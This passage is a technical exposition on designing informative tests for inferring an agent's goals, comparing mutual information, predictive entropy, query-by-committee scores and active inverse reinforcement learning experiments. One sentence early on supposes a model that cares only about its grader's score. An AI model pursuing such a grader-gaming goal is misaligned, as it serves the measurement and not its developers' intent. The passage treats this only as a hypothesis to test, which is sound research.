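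B is a better test than C whatever the investigator's credences. Lindley used his measure to rank some pairs of experiments without reference to a prior, and B and C are such a pair. An investigator could run B and then scramble the result, writing down "left" with probability 0.556 if the agent went left and with probability 0.438 if it went right. The investigator would then write "left" 55% of the time under the first hypothesis and 45% under the second, exactly as in C. Scrambling a result cannot add information about the goal, so C can never be worth more than B.

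In test D, one hypothesis predicts pure chance. If the agent goes right, the odds on the first hypothesis become 10 to 1. If it goes left, they become 1.9 to 1 against. The agent has only a 27.5% chance of going right, but the test still yields 0.21 bits on average. It would take at least 29 runs of test C to expect as much, because repeated runs of a test never yield more in total than the first run's score times the number of runs.

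If we discarded every situation in which the agent might be acting at random, we would lose D and many tests like it. A goal usually leaves the agent indifferent about many things, and the simplest way to test for it is often to offer a choice that matters only under a rival goal. For example, a model that cares only about its grader's score should have no preference between two solutions that the grader scores alike, while a model that cares about its developers' wishes might reliably pick the one they would prefer.

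More randomness can even make a test more informative. When one hypothesis predicts pure chance and the other predicts one action with certainty, a test with two actions gives 0.31 bits. A test with five gives 0.61, nearly as much as B, because an indifferent agent would then pick the favoured action only one time in five. Houlsby and colleagues explain BALD as a search for queries whose outcome is uncertain overall but for which each hypothesis makes a confident prediction. That describes B well but D badly. A test is informative if the outcome is less predictable to the investigator than it would be to someone who knew the goal, and this can be true even when one of the hypotheses predicts pure chance.

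### When the noise level is also unknown

So far each goal has come with one policy. An investigator who does not know how careful the agent is must give each goal a policy for each value of $\beta$, and then decide which uncertainty the test should reduce. Suppose that under both goals the agent prefers to go left, and that it is either careful, going left with probability 0.95, or careless, going left with probability 0.55. The investigator considers the two equally likely whatever the goal. If each combination of a goal and a degree of care counts as a separate hypothesis, the test scores 0.17 bits, all of which is information about the agent's care rather than its goal.

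Houlsby and colleagues' remedy is to average, within each goal and before taking the entropy, over the *nuisance parameters*, which are quantities that affect the outcome but do not interest the investigator. The term to subtract is then all the uncertainty about the action that would remain if the investigator knew only the goal. Here the probability of "left" is 0.75 under each goal and also 0.75 overall, so both entropies are 0.81 bits and the score is zero.

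### Why the randomness counts exactly once

Since the trouble with predictive entropy is that it rewards randomness, an investigator who strongly dislikes noisy tests might subtract more than the formula says. Others might subtract less, as a compromise between the two scores. With a weight $\lambda$ on the subtracted term, which for short is $W_t$, the score becomes

$$H_t - \lambda W_t = I_t + (1-\lambda)\,W_t.$$

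This score is the mutual information plus a bonus for randomness if $\lambda$ is below one, or minus a penalty for randomness if $\lambda$ is above one. A useless test has no mutual information, so its score is just the bonus or penalty. All useless tests get the same score only when $\lambda = 1$.

At a weight of one half, the jail square with its five pointless options scores 1.16 bits and B scores 0.81, so the investigator goes back to watching an agent in jail. At a weight of two, the scores are:

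| Test | B | E | D | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with weight two | 0.24 | −0.29 | −0.44 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

E now outranks D, so an investigator choosing between them would spend the whole budget on E. Using predictive entropy leads to the same mistake with test A, except that there the agent's predictability makes the test attractive.

Moving the weight closer to one makes these mistakes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. For any weight even slightly above one, there is an informative test in which both hypotheses are so close to a coin toss that the extra amount subtracted exceeds the mutual information. That test scores below zero, so it ranks below a test whose result is already known, which scores zero. For C, a weight of 1.008 is enough to cause this. For any weight below one, a plain coin toss scores above zero and beats some informative test in which both hypotheses are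 nearly certain of the same action and differ only a little.

A wrong weight can go unnoticed for a long time. Among the five tests, B scores highest for every weight from about 0.003 to 7.8, so an investigator who has a test as good as B will choose it under almost any version of the score. The weight matters when the best tests have been used up or were never available. Mutual information already subtracts the noise itself, but if noisy tests are undesirable for another reason, such as tiring the people who answer, the investigator can subtract a separate penalty, as Bıyık and colleagues did for each question.

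### Chance in the environment

A test often lasts longer than one action. The investigator starts the agent somewhere and records a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions that follows. Bajgar and colleagues adapted expected information gain to this case, whereas most earlier methods involved asking the demonstrator about isolated states. Longer tests include more chance events, which make a trajectory very hard to predict but need not dominate the score.

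They cancel, just as they do in Bayes' rule. Let the trajectory $\tau$ run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ with actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ in between. Its probability under hypothesis $h$ is

$$p(\tau \mid h) = \underbrace{p(s_0)\prod_k P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)}_{C(\tau)} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_k \pi_h(a_k \mid s_k)}_{A_h(\tau)}.$$

The factor $C(\tau)$ collects everything that the environment decides, and $A_h(\tau)$ everything that the agent decides. Only the second depends on the goal. In the Jensen–Shannon form, the score is the average of the logarithm of $p(\tau \mid h)$ over the predictive probability of $\tau$. That predictive probability is $C(\tau)\sum_{h'} p(h')\,A_{h'}(\tau)$, so $C(\tau)$ appears above and below the line:

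$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{A_h(\tau)}{\sum_{h'} p(h')\,A_{h'}(\tau)}\right].$$

Randomness in the environment adds the same number of bits to the predictive entropy and to the expected within-hypothesis entropy, so subtracting one from the other removes those bits. Suppose a lamp lights up in one of eight colours at random after the agent's move in test E. The predictive entropy rises from 0.286 to 3.286 bits, so an investigator who looked for unpredictable outcomes would choose this test first. The within-hypothesis entropy also rises by 3 bits, so the mutual information is still zero.

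The outcome of a chance event carries no information about the goal, but the event's probability can affect how much the investigator learns. If test E ends at a door that opens half the time, and the agent faces test B behind it, the whole trajectory scores half as much as B, or 0.31 bits. The agent may also take the odds into account, as when a robot that dislikes lava keeps further away from it on a slippery floor. Such precautions are part of the agent's policy, so they stay in $A_h(\tau)$ and count as evidence.

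Robots that explore to learn how the world works face the same problem with the roles exchanged. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), the unknowns are parameters of the environment, and the robot knows its own policy. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum, and differentiating it with respect to the unknown parameters removes the terms for the starting state and the robot's choices. Only the terms for the environment's transitions remain, and in the goal-inference problem those terms are part of $C(\tau)$.

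*CIG* (2026), also on exploration, drops the whole subtracted term. Its robot compares several learned models of the environment, which all assume the same constant noise in every step. This is the condition under which maximum entropy sampling is exact, but policies under different goals rarely meet it.

### The first experiments with the score

Melville and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to choose data six years before BALD was named. They trained 15 decision trees on random resamples of the same data, used each tree to estimate class probabilities for every unlabelled item, and gave preference to labelling the items on which those probabilities diverged most. On 12 two-class datasets, they compared this with an older method based on the variance of the trees' predictions. The new score gave a significantly lower squared error on nine datasets, by about 1% to 8%, and a higher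 one on two. In earlier work by two members of the team, the divergence had done less well than a simpler score when the aim was only to predict the right class. They took this to mean that the divergence is mainly useful for estimating probabilities accurately, which an investigator with several goal hypotheses also wants to do.

Houlsby and colleagues worked with a *Gaussian process classifier*, which covers infinitely many smooth functions that might separate two classes. Each function is a hypothesis, each item the learner can ask to have labelled is a test, and the label is the outcome. The entropy of the credences is not well defined in infinitely many dimensions, so the researchers needed the rearranged formula.

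Even then the team had to approximate, and they used a set of cancer data to measure how much information this lost. They compared the item that their shortcut chose with the most informative item, which they found by extensive simulation. Replacing the exact within-hypothesis entropy with a simple formula lost 0.16% of the information. Approximating the credences by a bell curve lost much more, 7.5% with a careful method and about 41% with a cruder one. The quality of the score depended far more on having the right credences than on computing the entropies exactly.

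The main experiments, now fifteen years old, compared BALD with eight other methods: random choice, maximum entropy sampling, a committee that votes on each label (with 2 or 100 members), a method based on support vector machines, an earlier information-based method for Gaussian processes, and three designed to minimise future classification errors directly. The team ran them on three artificial datasets, eight real classification datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and three preference datasets, where the label indicates which of two items is preferred.

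The first artificial dataset had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes, the second had a block of uninformative points far from the boundary, and the third had one class scattered over separate islands, like the squares of a checkerboard. Like maximum entropy sampling, the committees failed on the noisy block, because a vote does not record how confident each member was. The earlier information-based method failed differently, by picking mostly points of one class from the noisy block, which made its credences look sharper than they should have.

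Maximum entropy sampling matched BALD on the checkerboard, the dataset without noise. The committees usually came close to BALD as well. Maximum entropy sampling also matched BALD on many of the real datasets, which the team attributed to a lack of noise. That is plausible, but the match alone does not prove it, since noise that was equally strong at every point would also have left the ranking of points unchanged.

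Across the classification datasets, the team counted how many more labels than BALD each method needed to reach 97.5% of the accuracy available from the whole pool. Every other method needed more on average. The closest was one of the three methods that minimise errors, which needed a median of 1.4 extra labels. That difference was too small to be clear, but the method took far more computing time and had access to the test items in advance. Maximum entropy sampling and the committees were also close, but at least three quarters of the results for each favoured BALD.

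BALD sometimes chose badly at the very start. The team suspected that the cause was the settings that control how smooth the functions are, which they had fixed in advance to keep the comparison fair. With few labels, these fixed settings could make the classifier too sure of a poor fit and lead BALD to choose odd items. They suggested picking the first few items at random and adjusting the settings along the way.

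## Letting a committee of hypotheses vote

Calculating mutual information exactly requires the policy of every hypothesis, which is impractical when there is a continuum of them. A common alternative is to draw a few hypotheses at random, in proportion to their credences, and look for a test on which their predictions differ. The sample is called a *committee* and the method *query by committee*. Several formulas share that name, including mutual information and predictive entropy, but the oldest is different from both.

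### Committees without noise

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed the method for a learner that must discover a yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher about examples. The paper assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake and that the true rule is among those the learner considers. Each answer then eliminates every rule that contradicts it, and the remaining rules, known as the *version space*, stay equally credible. The committee is a random sample of these remaining rules, and the learner asks about an example that half of the committee classifies as positive and half as negative.

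Their simplest case is the game of finding a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is higher or lower than a chosen number. Most random questions soon become useless, because they fall outside the interval that earlier answers have left open. Asking about the midpoint halves the interval and yields 1 bit every time. A committee comes close to this without calculating the midpoint. If two members each guess a number at random from the remaining interval, a question drawn at random between their guesses yields about 0.82 bits on average, and larger committees get closer to 1 bit. Avoiding the calculation matters more for complicated rules, where the shape of the version space makes its volume impractical to calculate.

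Without noise, the information a question is expected to provide equals the entropy of its predicted answer. Maximum entropy sampling therefore selects the question that is most informative in expectation, and the committee approximates this method.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a version with only two members. The learner receives examples at random and draws two surviving rules for each. It discards the example if the rules agree; otherwise, it asks for the answer and removes the rules that got it wrong. They proved that if these questions always yield at least some fixed amount of information on average, the learner's error falls exponentially with the number of answers. The proof assumes that the rules are "deterministic and noiseless".

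The paper also explains why the examples should be random. Suppose there are two hidden numbers, and each question concerns one of them. A learner that always picks the most informative question could keep halving the interval for the first number, gaining 1 bit each time, and never learn anything about the second. An investigator could make the same mistake by measuring an agent's dislike of mud ever more precisely while ignoring its dislike of water. Random examples prevent this because the probability that two committee members disagree about a random question is one third of the width of the interval for the number it concerns. Once the first interval is narrow, nearly all the questions that pass the filter are about the second number.

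### Four ways to count votes

This scheme does not fit an agent that acts partly at random, because the agent's actions rarely rule out a hypothesis and each hypothesis predicts probabilities instead of a single answer. *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dagan and Engelson, 1995) extended committees to probabilistic models, and *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) compared several versions of the method. The extension requires deciding what counts as a vote.

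With *hard votes*, each member names only its most probable action. If $V(a)$ of the $N$ members name action $a$, the hard vote entropy is

$$-\sum_a \frac{V(a)}{N}\log_2\frac{V(a)}{N}.$$

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan used this formula, divided by its highest possible value so that the score runs from 0 to 1. With *sampled votes*, each member's vote is an action drawn at random from its policy, and the same formula is applied to these votes. The score then varies with the draws, so its average is more useful than any single result.

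With *soft votes*, each member divides its vote among the actions in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. An action's share of the vote is then its average probability across the committee, so soft vote entropy is the same as predictive entropy.

The fourth score, *KL divergence to the mean*, compares whole policies instead of counting votes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\pi_i \,\|\, \bar\pi).$$

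Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of member $i$, and $\bar\pi$ is the committee's average prediction. This is the Jensen–Shannon form of mutual information, with the committee used in place of the full set of hypotheses.

For the five tests, let the committee consist of the two hypotheses, with one vote each:

| Test | Hard vote entropy | Sampled vote entropy (average) | Soft vote entropy | KL divergence to the mean |
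|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.860 | 0.998 | 0.620 |
| C | 1 | 0.505 | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| D | 0 or 1 | 0.500 | 0.849 | 0.205 |
| E | 0 | 0.095 | 0.286 | 0 |

(All figures are in bits. With two votes, the entropy is 1 bit if they differ and 0 if they agree, so the sampled column is also the probability that the votes differ.)

### What a hard vote leaves out

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan were trying to avoid wasted questions. Their example is a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A learner that has seen enough flips will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time, and more flips will not improve its predictions. If the learner measured only how uncertain its best model's prediction of the next flip is, it would keep requesting flips of this coin. Hard votes solve the problem because once the evidence shows that heads is more likely, every committee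 member votes for heads and the score drops to zero.

The share of votes for an action estimates the probability that a randomly drawn hypothesis has that action as its favourite. Hard vote entropy therefore measures how much the investigator would learn from being told the agent's most probable action. A single run of B nearly reveals that action. In C, the investigator would need hundreds of runs to reliably tell whether "left" has a probability of 0.55 or 0.45. Hard vote entropy is 1 bit for both tests, although one run of B yields about 86 times as much information as one run of C.

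Hard votes can also give a good test a score of zero. In test D, the first hypothesis gives both actions a probability of 0.50, so its vote depends on how the investigator breaks the tie. If that probability were 0.55, both hypotheses would vote "left" and the score would be zero. The test's mutual information would still be 0.17 bits, about 24 times that of C.

In test A, both members have a tie. If both break ties by naming "left", they agree and A correctly scores zero. If they break ties at random, their votes differ half the time, and when they differ A scores as high as B. Investigators seldom see exact ties because they have to estimate the policies. If they estimate A's two probabilities as 0.51 and 0.48, the votes split and the score is 1 bit. Better estimates would be closer to 0.50, but the votes could still split because each estimate would fall above or below it. With ten equally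 good actions, independent errors in the estimates would make the two members name different favourites 90% of the time.

More observations of the agent don't fix this either. Suppose the investigator estimates the heads probability of a fair coin by flipping it $n$ times, then draws a large committee from the resulting credences. The members' probabilities scatter around the observed frequency with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and the observed frequency differs from 0.5 by a similar amount. Both amounts shrink at the same rate, so the share of members that vote "heads" doesn't converge as $n$ grows and remains about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The hard vote entropy averages 0.72 bits after 100 flips and after 1,000, although after 1,000 the mutual information between the coin's heads probability and the next flip has fallen to about 0.0007 bits.

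Argamon-Engelson and Dagan simulated machines with 50 and 100 colours of coin, and the two-member committee requested flips less and less often as it learned. They drew the coins' probabilities of heads at random, so an exactly fair coin was very unlikely. Exact ties are much more common in goal inference, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions may choose between them with equal probability.

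### The coloured coins

To explain their choice of score, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan describe a machine that announces the colour of a coin, flips it and charges the learner to see the result. The chance of heads depends only on the colour. They give a committee of four models for three colours, which also allows a comparison with mutual information:

| Colour | Probability of heads under the four models | Hard vote entropy | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of the models | Mutual information |
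|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.799 | 0.677 | 0.123 |

(The printed table swaps the words "heads" and "tail" in the green column, which does not change the vote entropy.)

All four models predict that red coins favour heads, so the hard votes on red are unanimous. The votes split evenly on blue and three to one on green. Hard vote entropy therefore ranks blue first, but mutual information ranks green first by a factor of 17. The rankings differ because the models' predicted probabilities of heads for blue are nearly identical, though they fall on both sides of one half, while those for green vary widely.

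The team preferred blue because their learner has to predict whether each coin will land heads or tails, and the best prediction depends only on whether the probability of heads is above or below one half. Even a single blue flip helps. Before seeing it, the learner can do no better than guess. If it then predicts whichever side came up, its expected accuracy on later blue flips rises to 50.5%. One green flip cannot change the learner's prediction, because heads remains more likely on average even after a tail.

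An investigator who wants to know which model is true should flip the green coin. A tail raises the credence in the first model from 0.25 to 0.54, and a head lowers it to 0.16. A blue flip only moves the combined credence in the first two models from 0.50 to 0.55 or 0.45. If each model stands for a goal, the investigator learns far more about the goal from the green coin, even though that knowledge might not change anyone's best guess about the next flip.

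The main experiment also concerned prediction. The program had to label English words as nouns, verbs and so on, and the team counted only words that could have more than one label. The program needed 98,000 such words to reach 92.6% accuracy when it learned from every sentence it saw, and between 18,000 and 25,000 when committees chose the sentences. The simplest version, which had two members and no settings to tune, did about as well as the others. After some training, the normalised vote entropy averaged 0.25 on words the program labelled correctly and 0.66 on those it got wrong. These results show that hard votes can find likely errors, which was the aim. The team did not test mutual information, so the results do not show how hard votes compare with it.

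### Sampled votes

Sampled votes partly reflect how confident each member is. In C, a member that gives "left" a probability of 0.55 will often vote "right", so its vote is weak evidence of which action it favours. In B, each member nearly always votes for its favourite. As a result, the two votes differ 86% of the time in B and only about half the time in A and C. This score correctly ranks B first among the five tests.

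It does less well with the others. A and D both score 0.50, although A is useless and D provides 0.21 bits of information. C scores slightly higher than D, even though D provides about 28 times as much information.

A useless test can score higher than B if it has enough actions. When both hypotheses predict a uniform choice among $n$ actions, their votes differ with probability $1-1/n$. This is 0.80 for the five options in the jail square, but for ten options it is 0.90, which is higher than B's 0.86. A test on which a language model phrases the same reply in ten equally likely ways under either goal would therefore look more informative than a test on which the two goals lead to nearly opposite behaviour.

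Collecting more votes makes the problem worse. If each hypothesis votes twice, the average entropy is 0.94 bits for B and 0.78 for A, which already narrows B's lead. As the number of votes grows, the vote shares approach the predictive distribution, so the score approaches predictive entropy. Beyond about 290 votes in total, A scores higher than B.

Including each hypothesis on the committee also matters. If the investigator instead draws two members independently, they will be the same hypothesis half the time. The probability that their votes differ then equals the volume removal score, which ranks A slightly above B.

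There is a simple repair. The investigator can also measure how often two votes from the same hypothesis differ and subtract the average of those rates. Kirsch and Gal derive this correction by replacing $-\log p$ with $1-p$ in the formula for mutual information. What remains is the variance of each action's probability across the hypotheses, summed over the actions:

$$\Bigl(1-\sum_a \bar\pi(a)^2\Bigr)-\sum_h p(h)\Bigl(1-\sum_a \pi_h(a)^2\Bigr)=\sum_a \operatorname{Var}_h\bigl[\pi_h(a)\bigr].$$

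Tests A to E now score 0, 0.361, 0.005, 0.101 and 0, which ranks them in the same order as mutual information does. Any test on which the hypotheses make identical predictions scores zero, however many actions it has.

The corrected score still undervalues actions whose probability is near zero under one hypothesis. Suppose "left" has probability 0 under one hypothesis and 0.10 under the other. The variance score is the same as for C, but the mutual information is 0.052 bits, about seven times C's, because a single "left" would refute the first hypothesis.

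### Comparing whole policies

McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, adapted query by committee to sorting documents into categories. They measured disagreement by KL divergence to the mean, as Argamon-Engelson and Dagan report, and favoured documents that resembled many others. Their method needed less than two-thirds as many labelled documents as earlier committee methods. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the KL divergence contributed.

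Argamon-Engelson and Dagan thought it unclear whether the divergence had any advantage over their simpler vote entropy. They report that McCallum and Nigam had tried vote entropy on documents arriving one at a time and found it worse than learning from every document. Their own explanation was that the method picked too many unusual documents, which a different measure of disagreement would not necessarily fix. For goal inference, the divergence has the advantage of giving a useless test like A a score of zero.

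The divergence has this advantage only if the investigator uses the members' full probabilities. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) lists both vote entropy and the average KL divergence, and notes that members can cast hard or soft votes. If every member puts all its probability on its favourite action, the two scores are equal. A member that votes for $a$ then has a divergence of $-\log_2 (V(a)/N)$ from the average, and the mean of these divergences is the hard vote entropy. Reducing each prediction to a single action before computing the divergence therefore discards the information that distinguishes B from C.

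The survey also mentions pooling the members' predictions and applying an ordinary uncertainty score to the result. When the score is entropy, this method is called soft vote entropy. It uses a committee but does not measure disagreement among its members.

The committee must also reflect the current credences. If the investigator still gives each hypothesis one equal vote after a run of B ends in "left", the KL score for a second run stays at 0.62 bits instead of dropping to 0.26. Weighting the members by their credences gives the right score, and drawing a new committee after every test approximates it if the committee is large enough.

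Researchers sometimes deliberately draw a committee that doesn't match the credences. In several of their language experiments, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan drew five members from a distribution with 50 times the normal variance. They found by trial and error that such settings worked well for labelling words. A KL divergence computed from such a committee would not equal the expected information gain, because the members would disagree more than the evidence warrants.

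### When hard votes are exact

Hard vote entropy equals mutual information if the agent always takes its most probable action and the investigator weights votes by credence. The policies are then deterministic, so mutual information equals predictive entropy. An action's predictive probability is the total credence of the hypotheses that predict it, which is also its share of the hard vote, so the hard votes have the same entropy. Sampled and soft votes always match hard votes in this case, so all four scores agree. Seung and colleagues' noise-free rules are an example.

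If the agent always picks the more probable action, the 0.55 and 0.45 in test C become certain and opposite predictions. One run of C then settles the question, so the full bit that hard votes assign to it is correct. An investigator who can run the agent without sampling can sometimes create this situation.

The hypotheses must also predict how the agent breaks ties. An agent that always goes left in A may do so out of habit, and its choice is not evidence about its goal unless the two hypotheses predict different habits. If the investigator assigns the tied votes arbitrarily, A can still score 1 bit without providing any information.

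Hard votes are no longer exact when the agent is noisy. This is why the voting committees that Houlsby and colleagues tested did badly on the dataset with a noisy block.

### One name for different formulas

Recent work often uses "query by committee" for a score that subtracts each member's own uncertainty. In *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a program learns the rule a person uses to judge whether words are positive or negative. It samples possible rules from its current credences. For each set of words it might show, it calculates the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The paper calls this an approximation based on query by committee, but it is the formula for mutual information.

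The subtraction matters there because some words are neutral. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues point out that people's answers about a word like "table" vary mostly because of noise, so the program would learn little by asking again. The program can also ask a person to rank four words, which have 24 possible orders. If the words were all equally neutral under every hypothesis, two sampled votes would name different orders 96% of the time, but the mutual information between the ranking and the hypotheses would be zero.

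Kirsch and Gal note that researchers outside the Bayesian tradition know mutual information as query by committee. In the documentation for the software library scikit-activeml, *Query-by-Committee (QBC) with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* describes a score that compares each model's predictions with the committee's average. An investigator who reads that a study used query by committee therefore needs to check the formula before concluding how it treats randomness.

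The variants waste tests in different circumstances:

| Score | Equivalent to | When it wastes tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hard vote entropy | Mutual information, if the agent always takes its most probable action | When the hypotheses narrowly favour different actions, or when ties and estimation errors decide the votes. It also overlooks tests where the hypotheses share a favourite but differ in how strongly they favour it. |
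| Sampled vote entropy, with one vote per hypothesis | The probability that the votes differ, if there are two hypotheses | When an agent chooses at random among many actions. It can also rate a useless test as highly as a moderately informative one. |
| Sampled vote entropy, with many votes | Approximately predictive entropy | When all hypotheses predict nearly uniform choices, even if there are only two actions. |
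| Soft vote entropy | Predictive entropy | When the agent's own randomness makes the outcome hard to predict. |
| KL divergence to the mean | Mutual information, if the committee reflects the credences | When the committee is out of date or unrepresentative, or when errors in the members' policies look like disagreement. |

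## Experiments on inferring rewards and preferences

Researchers can't directly observe a real agent's goals, so they usually compare ways of choosing tests on simulated agents. They pick a reward function, program an agent to act on it, and measure how quickly an investigator who sees only the agent's actions can infer the reward function.

Bajgar and colleagues first did this for their workshop paper, in the 6-by-6 grid with the jail square, and then on a larger scale for the 2025 paper on apprenticeship. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, which ends the run, and loses 1 point for each ordinary square. The investigator knows these values but not the penalties for mud, water and lava, and starts by treating every penalty from 0 to 100 points as equally likely. At each step, the investigator chooses a starting square and observes one demonstration from it.

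The agent follows a Boltzmann policy and the investigator knows its $\beta$, which was 1 in the workshop paper and 4 in the later one. With rewards this large, the agent rarely makes large mistakes even when $\beta$ is 1. At that value, if one of two actions is worth 5 points more than the other, the agent picks it 99.3% of the time. Much of the remaining randomness comes from choices between actions of equal or nearly equal value.

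After each step, the team recorded the entropy of the investigator's credences about the rewards and how well an apprentice would do if it acted on those credences. An apprentice's *regret* is the number of points by which it falls short of the best possible policy.

### Stuck in jail

Kweon, Hwang and Park had proposed a rule for choosing whole trajectories in 2023, the only earlier one that Bajgar and colleagues knew of. Under this rule, known as *action entropy*, the investigator works out the predictive entropy of the agent's action in each state and adds these entropies up along the path that the agent is expected to take:

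$$K(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Bigl[\sum_k H\bigl(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

A run that starts in jail never ends, so the sum would grow without limit. For the workshop paper, the team therefore cut trajectories off after 15 steps. Each step in jail adds log₂ 5 bits, for a total of about 34.8 bits. No other start can score higher, because no step can add more than log₂ 5 bits and a trajectory that reaches the goal ends early.

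An investigator who follows this rule therefore starts the agent in jail every time. This happened in both papers, and the investigator never learned anything about mud, water or lava.

For the later paper, Bajgar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 random draws of the penalties. In all 16, the investigators who used information gain, which gives the jail square a score of zero, learned an optimal policy within 10 steps. The only problem with action entropy here was that it did not subtract the randomness that would remain in the agent's actions if its rewards were known.

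A jail is an extreme case, but a few tied actions are enough to make predictive entropy misleading. Suppose that in one state three actions are tied for best, and that in another state one of two actions is best but the investigator doesn't know which. In both states, the agent almost never takes the remaining actions. The state with the tie has a predictive entropy of 1.58 bits, but the investigator learns nothing from testing it. The other has a predictive entropy of only 1 bit, but nearly all of it is information about which action is best if the agent is reliable. Squares where the run is already over cause the same problem if the investigator can choose them, because no action has any effect there.

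The workshop paper also tested a rule that picks the state where the investigator is least sure of the action values. This score does not account for the randomness in the agent's choices. On the jail grid, the rule beat choosing states at random only at first and then fell behind, because it kept returning to states whose uncertainty no demonstration could remove. This can happen, for example, because a Boltzmann agent's choices depend only on the differences between action values. If every route crosses the same lava, the unknown penalty for lava makes every value uncertain but does not affect the agent's choice. A useful score therefore has to measure uncertainty about things that affect the agent's actions.

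### Grids without a jail

The team also used grids in which every square has its own random reward, mostly between −10 and 10 points. These grids have no jail, so they are a fairer test of action entropy. On the 7-by-7 grids of the workshop paper, action entropy did better than random choice for a while and then levelled off. On the 8-by-8 grids of the later paper, with $\beta = 2$, it made little progress after about 50 of the 150 steps. By then it was choosing states where several actions were about equally good.

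Bajgar and colleagues suggest that action entropy and information are correlated early on, when the investigator knows little, but diverge later. Test B shows why. The agent's own randomness makes up 38% of the predictive entropy in B at the start, and about 90% when the investigator's credence in the first hypothesis has reached 0.99. An investigator who keeps choosing tests by predictive entropy is therefore increasingly choosing them for their noise. A short trial could easily miss this, because the rule does well at the beginning.

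The workshop paper also compared long and short tests. The investigator learned more from a whole trajectory than from a single action. But on the random grids, observing the same number of single actions in separately chosen states was more informative than observing one trajectory. On the jail grid this made little difference, since nearly all the information came from a few squares. Which kind of test is better depends on whether it is harder to set up a new situation or to keep watching.

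All these results come from favourable conditions. The simulated agent follows exactly the formula that the investigator assumes, with a known $\beta$, and the true rewards are drawn from the investigator's prior. The experiments show how the scores compare when one of the hypotheses is correct, but they give little evidence about agents that none of the hypotheses describes.

### A rule based on possible losses

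One older rule, from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did about as well as information gain. It uses an apprentice that acts on what the investigator has learned so far. For each state, the investigator calculates how many points the apprentice might lose from there under each plausible reward function. The state's score is the loss that the apprentice has only a small chance of exceeding (5% in these experiments). The investigator then watches the agent in the state with the highest score.

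On the 8-by-8 grids, with tests that showed a single action, this rule roughly matched information gain in the entropy of the credences and the apprentice's regret. On 10-by-10 grids, it kept up with information gain in learning the rewards.

This is probably because the agent's random choices do not affect the score. In jail, every policy has the same value under any given reward function, so the apprentice cannot lose value there and the score is zero. The grid experiments are therefore strong evidence against predictive entropy, but weaker evidence that an investigator needs mutual information in particular.

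The two can still disagree, because a large possible loss doesn't imply a large amount of information. Bajgar and colleagues describe an agent that passes two junctions in a row. At the first, one way gains 2 points and the other loses 2. At the second, the gain and loss are 10 points each. The investigator knows the amounts but not which way is which. If later rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones, the apprentice has more to lose from the first junction, because a mistake there can be followed by a mistake at the second. The risk-based rule therefore picks the first.

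Suppose each reward counts for 10% less than one received a step earlier, and the apprentice is equally likely to start at either junction. Its expected loss is 10.5 points. (The paper gives this figure as 6 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor, but its terms add up to 6 + 5γ.) Learning the right way at the first junction reduces the loss to 9.5, and learning the right way at the second reduces it to 1, so the second junction is the better test for training an apprentice. For an investigator who wants to know the agent's rewards, the two tests are almost equally good if the agent is reliable, since each settles one question with two equally likely answers.

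### Learning the reward or learning what to do

The same distinction appears in the 2025 paper, which applies mutual information to two unknowns. *Reward-EIG* (for expected information gain) is the mutual information between the agent's trajectory and the reward function. *PAC-EIG* is the mutual information between the trajectory and a list of facts about the apprentice's choices. For each state and each alternative action, the list records whether the apprentice's choice is at least as good as the alternative, slightly worse, or worse by more than a set tolerance. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the apprentice is very likely to be close to the best policy.

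An investigator who uses Reward-EIG, unlike one who uses PAC-EIG, may run further tests to find out exactly how bad a square is when everyone already knows to avoid it.

Measuring information about the apprentice's total loss can go badly wrong, though it might seem simpler. Suppose the apprentice can take a safe action worth 0 points or choose between two others, one worth 50 and the other worth −100, without knowing which is which. It sensibly takes the safe action. The best action is worth 50 in either case, so the loss is certainly 50 points. The score is therefore zero, because there is nothing left to learn about the size of the loss, even though one look at the agent would probably show which action is worth 50.

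The two scores diverged on the 10-by-10 grids, where every run began on one of two squares and large parts of the grid hardly mattered. A variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to squares the apprentice often visits brought the apprentice's regret to zero by step 50, well ahead of the other methods. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active IRL* (2025), the journal version, credits this result to PAC-EIG without mentioning the weighting. According to the fuller version of the paper, plain PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and the risk-based rule, so the improvement came from the weighting. On the 8-by-8 grids, where a run could begin anywhere, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG performed about equally well on both scores.

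PAC-EIG comes with a proof that an investigator who uses it will not get stuck. As long as the apprentice might still be making a serious mistake, some state offers at least a fixed minimum of information. Since the total uncertainty is finite, this limits the number of tests. The limit is extremely loose. For an 8-by-8 grid and the settings in the paper, with a 90% chance of losing less than 0.1 points, the formula allows about 15 trillion demonstrations. The team does not claim that the limit is tight, but it is useful because it rules out the endless repetition that action entropy produced in jail.

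### Counting different probabilities

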